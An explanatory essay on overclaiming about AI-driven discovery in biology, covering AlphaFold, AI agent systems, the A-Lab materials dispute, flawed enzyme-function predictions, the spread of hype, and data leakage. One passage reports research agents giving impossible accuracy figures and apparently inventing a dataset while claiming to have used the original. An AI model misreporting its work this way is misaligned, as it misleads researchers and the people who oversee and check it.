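# The dispute over AI-driven science in biology: exaggerated claims, hostile debate and how to judge the papers

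## How biology uses AI and how its claims are checked

Biologists have worked with machine learning for decades. In *Opinion and perspectives on artificial intelligence biology*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recall that researchers applied an early kind of neural network to protein structure a year after the network was published. For most of the time since, such programs sorted and extrapolated from people's measurements, and few outsiders took notice. That changed around 2020, when one program began to predict the shapes of proteins well enough to alter how laboratories worked. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and research groups announced that their systems had made biological discoveries. Some biologists welcomed the announcements, while others accused the companies, often angrily, of claiming far more than they had shown. Much of the dispute is about evidence, so this section first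 describes how biologists normally judge it.

### What biologists claim and how they check it

Most contested cases involve a claim about a protein's shape, a gene's function, or a drug's effect.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it can do in a cell. To find the shape, structural biologists crystallize the protein and record how the crystals scatter X-rays, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. Finding one structure could take months or years (Jedlička 2026, *Quo Vadis?*).

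A gene is a stretch of DNA, usually one that carries the instructions for a protein. One common way to learn what a gene does is to remove it and see what breaks, as Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research* puts it in describing how laboratories use the company's AI model, Claude. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that emerged around 2012, made it easy to remove genes. If cells without the gene stop dividing, the gene probably plays a part in division. Because the handling itself might have stopped them, the experiment needs a control, meaning cells that were handled the same way but kept the gene. Even with a good control, the experiment doesn't show how the gene does its work. That explanation is called a mechanism, and finding it usually takes many more experiments.

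Researchers check claims about a drug in stages, first in cells in a dish, then usually in animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials look mainly at safety, phase 2 trials look for early signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials test the benefit in a larger group of patients. A well-run trial assigns the drug at random, and neither patients nor doctors know who received it. Drugs fail at every stage, so "works in cells" and "works in patients" are very different claims. A treatment for lung scarring that came out of generative AI gave promising results in a randomised phase 2a trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence at the Intersection of Chemistry and Materials Science*. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, announced in September 2026 that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose.

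All of these are wet-lab experiments or trials, meaning tests on real molecules, cells or organisms rather than computations. Biologists then write up the results in a paper, which many first post as a preprint, a version that anyone can read but no journal has vetted. A journal sends the paper to peer reviewers, a few specialists who look for missing controls and unsupported conclusions. Reviewers almost never repeat the experiments. Repeating them is called replication, and most papers are never replicated.

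These checks work less well than this outline suggests, which matters when people judge AI by the standard of human research. Codon's early 2023 essay *AI for Science* collected some of the evidence. Other laboratories could replicate fewer than half of the high-profile papers in cancer biology, partly because the papers described their methods too vaguely. Two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, needed a year to work out why the same protocol gave them different results. Most randomised trials of heart drugs reported a benefit until 2000, when the main US funder began to require researchers to register their hypotheses in advance. After that, most trials found no benefit.

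### What the AI systems take in and put out

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known specialised predictor, a program that does one scientific task. A user enters a protein's amino-acid sequence. The program compares it with related sequences from other organisms and returns a three-dimensional structure, with a confidence score for each part. The second version became well known in 2020 through a blind test, in which entrants did not know the answers. AlphaFold 3 was first published without its code, which caused a separate dispute. It can also model DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

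Researchers check an AlphaFold structure by measuring the real one, and the prediction can help them do so. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters in each direction but not the phase, which is also needed to reconstruct the molecule. Researchers can recover the phases if they start from a model that already resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* reports many cases in which an AlphaFold prediction served as that model, including some where every model based on known structures had failed. A badly wrong prediction generally does not fit the X-ray data, so the experiment also tests the prediction. In malaria research, Jedlička recounts, a combination of AlphaFold and laboratory work produced the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein on the parasite's surface whose structure the leading experimental methods had failed to determine.

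Developers train foundation models on huge collections of data and then adapt them to many tasks. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion adjustable parameters and learned from 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, drawn from every domain of life. It gives a sequence a plausibility score, which researchers use to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, and it can also generate new sequences. Cell models use measurements of which genes are active in individual cells, and some predict how that activity would change if a scientist disabled a gene or added a drug.

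To check such a prediction, a laboratory has to make the change and measure the outcome. One experiment covers one change in one type of cell, while the model can predict the effects of millions of changes. Zhang and colleagues describe these models as compressing data into associations with predictive power. A correct prediction does not explain the outcome, so a model may accurately predict which stretches of DNA are open for a cell to read without revealing the process that opens them. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers need other kinds of evidence to identify a mechanism, such as experiments that disturb the system or proof that the prediction holds in other species.

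The newest systems are AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running code and using tools. Makers often call a group of cooperating agents an "AI scientist". A researcher types in a goal in ordinary language, sometimes with data attached, and gets back ranked hypotheses, proposed experiments, data analyses or a whole manuscript. The standard examples in biology are Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss, with ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. The drug showed encouraging results in cells.

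An agent's report takes more work to check than any of these other outputs, because it can go wrong at any step from the reading to the conclusion. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leads, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one invented claim deep inside a long report can be enough to undermine the whole report. Failures can also look like successes. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two agent systems for research. One, from the company Sakana AI, reported 95 and sometimes 100 per cent accuracy on data to which the testers had deliberately added so much noise that such scores were impossible. Both systems sometimes appeared to have invented a dataset, analysed it, and reported that they had used the original. Nobody would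 catch this by reading the paper. Shah wants journals to audit the code and the logs of the run. A biological hypothesis that passes this audit still has to be tested in the wet lab.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

AI has advanced fastest in fields where results are easiest to check. In mathematics, a person or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then verifies every step. This check takes very little computing and either accepts or rejects the proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with Lean, has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such a system can generate thousands of wrong proofs and waste only computing time, because the checker rejects them.

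*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a preprint by Zitnik and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Tests are slow partly because cells need time to grow, which robots can't speed up. The partial information is a more serious problem. A drug that reduces scarring in liver cells in a dish may still do nothing in a patient, whose liver has a blood supply and an immune system. If the drug fails in the dish, the dose may have been wrong or that batch of cells poor. Neither result settles the question the way a checked proof settles a theorem, and some claims can't be tested directly, for technical or ethical reasons.

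*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found nine systems that run the full cycle from idea to test and back. Seven close the cycle with a software check. For another, the only evidence that it closes the cycle is its developers' own report. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates today's language models, had its cycle validated by physical experiment. By that count, no biological system had reached that point by August 2026, although several had produced individual findings that laboratories then confirmed.

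A proof checker can show that a theorem holds, but not whether it is important. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved a million-dollar problem, an article in Scientific American accepted the solution but questioned whether that problem was the one that mattered. One mathematician complained that the models had used his work without credit. Biologists also argue about importance and credit, but usually before it is settled whether the finding is true.

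Meanwhile, the number of hypotheses keeps growing. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that this abundance could hinder science without reliable ways to verify hypotheses at scale. Whether it does depends on how good the hypotheses are, and the two camps disagree about that.

### Enthusiasts and sceptics

The enthusiasts' better argument is that an AI system can help biologists by choosing what to test better than people do, whether or not it understands biology. Their opponents usually attack the claim that it does understand. Laboratories can run only so many experiments, so better choices make them more productive. Google DeepMind's best example involves Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates from his own reading and experience,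 and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regrowth. Five drugs in one laboratory make a small sample, and the account comes from the company that built the system, but comparing the system's choices with a researcher's is the right sort of test.

Others go further. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers AI already a significant participant in discovery and thinks the human part can shrink to setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. Semafor's technology newsletter predicted in July 2026 that future therapies would come from large-scale pattern recognition without human-like understanding. People at the companies tend to talk about bottlenecks. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute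 and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic and Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute describe agents taking over the analysis and annotation that can stretch projects into years. Cool credits an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which forecast decades of biological progress in five to ten years.

The sceptics' best arguments apply even if AI does its job well. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, published a critique in Nature in May 2026, on the day the journal ran the Co-Scientist and Robin papers. According to the newsletter *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, they cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers which found that AI seems to draw researchers towards the same solutions to known problems. They also worry about training, because young scientists acquire the judgement to supervise an AI through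 tedious work such as cleaning data and reading the literature. If agents do that work now, it is unclear who will be able to catch the agents' mistakes in fifteen years.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery, an uncatalogued pattern of DNA repeats around a known enzyme. Lucas Harrington, a biologist, objected to the word "discovery". He wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when somebody works out what the cluster does. His post spread widely, and the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed it.

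The two sides disagree less than it sounds on some points, since both accept that laboratory experiments must settle whether a prediction is right. Hardly anyone disputes that AlphaFold works. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) states the settled view in its full title, which adds that the predictions speed up experimental work without replacing it. Google DeepMind concedes that an agent can propose a genetic lead against ageing but cannot determine whether that lead works.

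They do disagree about pace. Producing ideas faster shortens a project only if a lack of ideas was holding it up. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects AI to compress decades of research into years, but points out that something other than ideas is often the obstacle. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protects against smallpox, but the campaign that eradicated the disease didn't begin until 1967 and took about ten years. Pannu blames the long gap on politics and coordination.

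They also disagree about what particular results show. Jedlička counts the drug candidates from Co-Scientist and Robin as contributions to discovery, while *Scientific slop*, a review from October 2026, calls the Co-Scientist results preliminary. Both descriptions fit the experiments, which were done on cells in dishes.

Another dispute is over who may announce a discovery. Normally, reviewers and rival laboratories assess a finding before it is accepted as a discovery, whereas a company can use the word for its own product on launch day. Harrington advised the companies to set a high bar now, so that people will recognise a fundamentally new mechanism when an AI finds one. MIT Technology Review, in an article summarised by Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), took a middle position. It held that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth pursuing is legitimate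 scientific work, and that a general-purpose chatbot able to do this is notable. But asking whether Claude itself made a discovery, it argued, forces a choice between calling the result a breakthrough and calling it a failure.

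## What counts as overclaiming, and why exaggerated claims spread

Biologists who object to an AI announcement usually complain that somebody has overclaimed, which means asserting more than the evidence offered supports. People can overclaim without lying, and even without being wrong. A company that announces a cure after testing a drug on cells has overclaimed, even if a later trial shows that the drug cures patients.

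Overclaiming needs a careful definition because nearly every scientific conclusion goes beyond the data. A researcher who tests forty mice wants to learn about mice in general. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) argues that how far is too far depends partly on values. The evidence a claim needs depends on how much harm would follow if it were false, and on who is listening. Experts reviewing a grant application can discount a hopeful sentence, while patients often can't. In 2020 several heads of state promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on two studies with fewer than forty patients each. People with lupus, who depended on the drug, then faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. Because judgments about overclaiming depend partly on values, two people can agree on every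 fact about an experiment and still disagree about whether its authors overclaimed.

### Hype, spin, error and fraud

In Intemann's account, people hype science when they exaggerate its benefits, or the evidence for those benefits, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence doesn't justify. They can do this by leaving things out. For example, journalists who covered athletes' injections of platelet-rich plasma mostly avoided stating that the treatment worked, but they also failed to mention that clinical trials had produced little evidence for it.

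Claims can also exaggerate risks, which Intemann calls alarmism. In 1995 American news agencies reported that 60 million people taking a class of blood-pressure drugs might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60 per cent. The risk mainly concerned patients who already had heart disease and took high doses of short-acting versions. Some patients stopped taking their medication. Overclaiming includes exaggerating either benefits or problems, so a critic who concludes from one failed test that AI can contribute nothing to biology has also overclaimed.

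Spin is a term from medical research for presenting a disappointing result so that it looks like a success. For instance, an author might stress a secondary measurement that happened to improve. In a 2010 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin in the conclusions of 58 per cent of the abstracts. Spin is hard to catch by checking sentences one at a time, because each can be accurate even when the overall account is misleading.

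Overclaiming can occur without faulty data or an intention to deceive, which distinguishes it from honest error and fraud. In an honest error, the evidence is faulty and the researchers don't know it. For example, a mislabelled sample can lead a careful team to a false conclusion that fits its data. Fraud involves deliberate falsehood, such as invented data. Intemann counts the blood-testing company Theranos as a case of fraud because it fabricated claims about what its technology could do.

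Forecasts and optimism differ from all of these because they concern the future. A scientist who hopes a method will lead to new drugs is optimistic, and one who predicts when it will do so is making a forecast. Either becomes an overclaim when the scientist presents the expected result as already obtained, or states it with more confidence than the reasons justify.

### The ladder of claims

Asking what kind of claim someone is making makes most overclaims about AI in biology easier to spot. The table uses an imagined drug for liver scarring as an example.

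| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computed score | A model ranks the compound first among 10,000 | The model's output, plus a record of how often its top choices succeed |
| Measured effect | The compound reduces scarring in liver cells | A controlled experiment that other laboratories can repeat |
| Known mechanism | It does so by blocking a particular enzyme | Experiments that alter the enzyme and rule out other explanations |
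| Practical use | It helps people with liver disease | Randomised trials in patients |

Overclaiming means making a claim on a higher rung than the evidence supports. A press officer who writes that an AI "found a treatment" when it ranked a compound is presenting a computed score as a practical use. Lucas Harrington made a similar complaint about Anthropic's enzyme announcement, saying that the company had called a pattern a discovery.

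The rungs don't always come in order, since a drug can have a proven use long before anyone knows its mechanism. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it acts until 1971. There are also large gaps within a rung, such as between an effect in a dish and one in a living animal.

Intemann gives a case from outside AI. In 2016 the Washington Post reported that a stem-cell experiment had "helped stroke patient walk". The trial was designed to test safety in 18 patients, six of whom suffered serious adverse effects. A patient did walk again, but the trial had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the cells were responsible. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, but the headline credited the treatment with a benefit that the trial could not have shown.

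### A test case: the robot laboratory's new materials

The best-documented dispute over an AI overclaim comes from materials science. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in a Nature paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The lab's robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Software interpreted the scattering to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it hadn't. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted.

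Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on X. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton to redo the analysis. In March 2024 Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

They found two main faults. The simpler one was poor analysis of the X-ray data. Every crystal structure scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern. To identify a powder, a chemist adjusts a model structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab's software did this automatically, and some of its models fitted badly. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the work was at "completely novice human level".

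The other fault concerned disorder. Potassium and sodium atoms can mix at random in a salt crystal, so any position may hold either. The computer predictions assumed that each element had its own fixed positions, because orderly crystals are much easier to calculate. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds in which the elements mix. They argued that a new ordered arrangement would count as a new material only if the researchers proved the order was real. They also objected that a good match to the expected compound is not enough, since researchers must check whether known materials explain the pattern equally well.

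Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but wrote that the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues answered formally in 2026 with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They explained that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Their manual reanalysis of the X-ray patterns, which independent reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because the training data had contained it by mistake. The paper's title now reads "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

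By the definition used here, the original paper overclaimed, whether or not this was intended. Readers of Nature take "novel materials" to mean materials nobody has made before, and the evidence did not establish that these were new. Whether the machine made the compounds it was meant to make is still partly in dispute. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, point out that the Berkeley team counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes, while the critics treat them as different materials. That explains some of the gap between the team's count of 36 successes and the critics' count of none, though the critics also thought the software had misidentified many products.

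Di Gianluca and colleagues then tested predictions from the large materials databases themselves. They melted together the ingredients of 34 predicted compounds and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three met that standard. Another formed a new structure, but not the predicted one, and ten formed disordered relatives of the target. The team used only one method of synthesis, and others might have worked better. Another group had succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions in a family of compounds that chemists understand well. Even so, the result suggests that a success rate of 71 per cent should have prompted suspicion.

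Three of the team's own targets also turned out to be known compounds, which they discovered only in a later, more thorough literature search. Like the A-Lab, they had relied on incomplete databases, but they found the mistake and reported it in the paper, so it remained an honest error.

A more modest claim would have held up. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who had no part in the dispute, thought the approach very interesting and worthy of a leading journal. Leeman and colleagues also praised the automation. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (November 2026) now treats the record as support for automated synthesis guided by X-ray analysis, and limits the claims of novelty as the correction does.

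### Can a forecast be an overclaim?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the American television programme 60 Minutes in 2025 that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade.

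No experiment can confirm a forecast in advance, so it would be unfair to demand the evidence that a finding needs, but the reasons behind the forecast still matter. Amodei argued that a small number of advances, such as CRISPR and cheap DNA sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that a much larger number of capable researchers could produce such advances perhaps ten times as fast. He accepted that experiments take time and that data are scarce, but argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs work weakly, and that a drug with a large effect gets through faster.

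People who expect politics and logistics to hold medicine back reject this argument, but Amodei states its conditions. His essay is a forecast, not an overclaim of the kind in the A-Lab's title. Its weak point is that nobody has said how to measure fifty years of progress in biology, though parts of the forecast can be tested against the diseases he expects medicine to defeat. Hassabis made his remark in a short interview, so critics have much less to examine.

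A forecast like this becomes an overclaim when somebody drops its conditions or presents a current result as proof that the acceleration has begun. A drug candidate that works in a dish shows that an AI can choose a good candidate. It is weak evidence of how many years that choice will save, because trials take up most of the time between a candidate and a medicine. A rise in the share of new drugs that pass their phase 2 trials would be better evidence.

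Past confident forecasts about AI in medicine are also a reason for caution. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was closer to right about the software's performance than about its practical use. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and in many countries cannot find enough of them.

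### Measuring exaggeration

Measuring exaggeration requires comparing what researchers wrote with what they found. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this comparison in *RIGOURATE*, using 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight AI models searched each paper for the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). When the models scored every claim again after seeing the peer reviewers' comments, the scores rose slightly on average.

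To demonstrate the method, the team rewrote a claim from a real paper several times, with an author's permission, and left the evidence unchanged. A version with the words "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained observations but no proof. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Across the collection, words of certainty such as "will", "fully" and "completely" were associated with higher scores.

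The scores are rough. Two people with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims by hand, and their agreement with the models was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, set 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The team used computer science papers and did not estimate how common exaggeration is, so their work doesn't show how often biology papers exaggerate.

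The method also has a limit that better models won't remove, because it only compares a paper with itself. An abstract can match its results section exactly and still make a false claim that other papers contradict. The A-Lab's claim of novelty failed partly because its team had missed older publications, and this kind of check would probably not have caught that.

### From press release to news to citation

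The classic study of how exaggeration spreads is about health research and predates the current wave of AI. Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University published it in the medical journal BMJ in 2014. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories that followed. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the paper's advice, claims of cause where the paper had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from animal studies.

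| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the hype in this sample was already in the press releases that universities sent to journalists, who often get the blame for it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have exaggerated the same findings independently. The same group repeated the study with newer press releases in 2019 and again found that exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news tended to go together. Sumner's team also found little sign that exaggerated press releases won more news coverage, which suggests that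 press officers could have been accurate without losing coverage.

The company that makes an AI tool often also writes the press release about it. Google DeepMind announced its own materials system, GNoME, on the day the A-Lab paper appeared, under the headline "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning". These materials were computed crystal structures. GNoME's predictions had also served as a cross-check on the A-Lab's targets, and some DeepMind researchers had co-written the paper. 404 Media noted that Google promoted the Berkeley result in its press release although Google had not carried out the experiment. Readers could easily take the A-Lab robot's syntheses as confirmation of GNoME's database of predictions.

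VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* covered Palgrave's objections a week after the paper's publication, but the correction took more than two years. Until then, the paper's title still contained the word "novel". In a separate critique, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the GNoME structures were at once new, credible and useful.

Exaggerated claims persist even longer in citations than in the news. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers from psychology, economics and general science journals whose findings other teams had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures were published. Only 12 per cent of the later citations mentioned the failed replication. A scientist who picks up a claim from a paper's introduction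 or a review may therefore never learn that it failed to replicate.

### The enzyme predictions

The most instructive biological case does not involve a company. Kim, Kim and colleagues presented the program DeepECtransformer in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Nature Communications, November 2023). The program predicts an enzyme's EC number from its amino-acid sequence. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and an EC number is a four-part code that classifies the reaction, from its general type to the specific reaction. The team trained a neural network on data drawn from 22 million enzymes. On test data it found far more of the correct codes than a standard search for similar sequences.

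The team then turned to *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that biologists have studied most. Around 1,600 of its genes still lack good experimental evidence of function. The program assigned EC numbers to 464 of the proteins these genes encode. The team produced three of them, YgfF, YciO and YjdM, in the laboratory and found that each could carry out its predicted reaction in a test tube. They concluded that their program could discover unknown functions.

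*Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Rachel Thomas, 2025) describes how the program gave YciO the function of a related protein, TsaC, which carries out the first step in a chemical modification that living cells need. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had worked on YciO more than a decade earlier. Her research had shown that *E. coli* cannot survive without TsaC, even when the cell makes extra YciO. If YciO did the same job, the extra YciO should have kept the cells alive.

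Both teams measured YciO's activity, but they compared it with different enzymes. Kim and colleagues reported that YciO worked several times faster than the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, compared it with TsaC from *E. coli* itself and found it more than 10,000 times slower. One would expect a trace of activity from a protein that shares an ancestor with TsaC and has since evolved a different function, possibly involving a different kind of RNA. Kim and colleagues interpreted activity measured in a test tube as the protein's role in the cell.

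The mistake led de Crécy-Lagard's team to examine the predictions one by one. For each of 453 proteins, they searched the literature and databases, chiefly UniProt, the main public protein catalogue.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct, on published evidence that UniProt had missed | 3 |
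| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Wrong or implausible repeats of the same label | 126 |
| Undecided | 42 |

Just over a third of the predictions were correct, and 54 per cent were wrong or implausible. Many of the correct answers were in the version of the database used for training, a case of data leakage. Some of the errors would have been obvious to any specialist. The program labelled one protein as the maker of mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It identified twelve proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of signalling enzyme, although none resembled that family and experiments had already shown that eight had other functions. These errors probably arose because a network without useful clues defaults to labels that were common in its training data.

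Of the three predictions that Kim and colleagues had tested, the one for YgfF was supported, the one for YciO was wrong, and the evidence on YjdM's role in the cell was unclear. Even a laboratory test of a random sample had therefore made the predictions look more accurate than they were, because it showed only whether each protein could perform a reaction, not whether the bacterium uses it for that purpose.

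The critics' verdicts are the judgements of one expert team, and the case against the repeated labels rests mostly on each protein's family, not on new experiments. Kim and colleagues had written that their predictions needed experimental validation and could serve as candidates for review. Their program is useful for spreading existing labels to similar proteins, but they overclaimed by presenting it as a way to discover unknown functions.

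Thomas, a data scientist, found that by June 2025 the Nature Communications article had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5 per cent on Altmetric, a service that tracks online attention to research. The critique, which was a preprint until the journal G3 published it in July, had drawn a small fraction of that attention. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the original had been out longer and appeared in a famous journal. But a biologist would need to read the critique before using the predictions.

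### Who gains from exaggeration

Scientists have an obvious motive to exaggerate, because a bold abstract helps a paper get past editors and reviewers, and papers bring jobs and grants. Olga Stavrova and colleagues reported in 2025 that papers with promotional language in the abstract receive more citations and public attention. This is a correlation, and scientists may well write more excitedly about better work, but a young researcher who notices the pattern still has little reason to be modest. Nerlich (2012) described the result using the sociologist Peter Weingart's phrase "discursive overbidding", in which each applicant has to promise a little more than the last.

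Universities want press coverage because it impresses donors, applicants and governments. Journals gain readers and citations from surprising results, but not from corrections. An AI company has more at stake than either, since a discovery in biology also advertises a general-purpose product to investors and customers who can't judge the biology. The company's results aren't necessarily false, but the people who choose the headline profit from a stronger claim, while a biologist outside the company has to spend unpaid weeks showing that the evidence supports only a weaker one.

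Checking predictions takes more work than producing them and brings little reward. Kim's team could generate hundreds with a trained network, while de Crécy-Lagard's had to look up each one. Reviewers don't have time to do this for every paper, and they often lack the specialised knowledge. The YciO error came to light because de Crécy-Lagard happened to have studied one of three proteins chosen at random. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in papers whose sampled proteins were unfamiliar to the people checking them.

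Critics also have incentives to exaggerate. A post that calls an AI result worthless is shared more widely than one that calls it moderately useful, and a sceptic can build a reputation on such posts.

### The case for bold claims

Defenders of bold claims argue that science needs enthusiasm. Intemann accepts that creating excitement is a legitimate goal of scientific communication, because a new field has to attract money and people before it has results. Some fields might never have started if their founders had promised only what the data showed.

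In the early 1990s, researchers promised that gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, would revolutionize medicine. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial, and much of the field stalled. American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses CRISPR. The early enthusiasts were right that gene therapy would work, but it took decades longer than they predicted. Their promises helped to fund the research, but also encouraged patients to expect benefits that the early trials could not deliver.

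Such examples are weaker support than they seem, because people remember the bold claims that came true and forget the ones that led nowhere. A claim that went beyond its evidence was still an overclaim, even if later work succeeds. The defence works best for forecasts and grant proposals, where the audience knows the claims are hopes. It doesn't excuse the word "novel" in the title of a research paper, because readers take it as a result.

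Sceptics also have a poor record of predicting what can't be done. The geneticist Phil Green's 1997 paper "Against a whole-genome shotgun" opposed a plan to read the human genome by breaking it into random fragments and reassembling them by computer. Three years later the company Celera and its academic partners assembled the fruit fly's genome this way, and the method became standard for large genomes. Celera's human genome was less clear evidence for the method, since it also drew on data from the public project.

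Vaccines are a starker example. When the American official Anthony Fauci suggested in early 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine might take 12 to 18 months, Paul Offit, who had helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, thought that was ridiculously optimistic. The fastest vaccine until then, against mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine tested in a large trial in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

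When AlphaFold 2 won a blind test of protein structure prediction in 2020, the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

In these cases the sceptics had inferred from past difficulty that the task would never be possible, which was itself an overclaim. Palgrave, Schoop and de Crécy-Lagard instead asked whether a particular paper's data supported its conclusions, and their central objections have held up. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but doubts about a specific result seem more likely to prove right than doubts about what a technology will ever do. De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues expect models that also use protein structure, neighbouring genes and reaction chemistry to do better, and they call the future of the field exciting.

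## Why a good test score may not mean a correct prediction

DeepECtransformer easily beat the standard method on its test data, yet more than half of its predictions for *E. coli* were wrong or implausible. Its developers had tested it in the usual way, by training it on part of their data and counting how many answers it got right on the rest. Most claims that an AI model can predict something in biology rest on this kind of score.

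A model's test score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or data on which researchers compare computational methods. A formula called a metric turns the model's answers and the true answers into a score. That score is meaningful only if it beats the score of a baseline, a simple method used for comparison. A fault in the test data, the baseline or the metric can make a weak model look strong. Even when all three are sound, a good score can mislead people who use the model to look for something rare.

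### When the model has already seen the answers

Data leakage occurs when test information reaches a model during training, which makes its test score too high. In the simplest case, the same item is in both the training and test sets. Leakage can be subtler in biology because evolution produces near copies. For example, the main form of haemoglobin has the same amino-acid sequence in humans and chimpanzees. If a researcher splits a protein collection at random, the human protein may end up in the training set and the chimpanzee one in the test set, and the model can then get the right answer by memorisation. Careful researchers therefore keep closely related proteins on the same side of the split, and do the same with cells from one patient.

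Leakage can also happen before training starts. Suppose a team uses its whole dataset to pick the 50 genes that best separate tumours from healthy tissue, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. The test patients' data have already influenced the choice of genes. With thousands of genes and few patients, this procedure can produce a high test score even when the data are pure noise.

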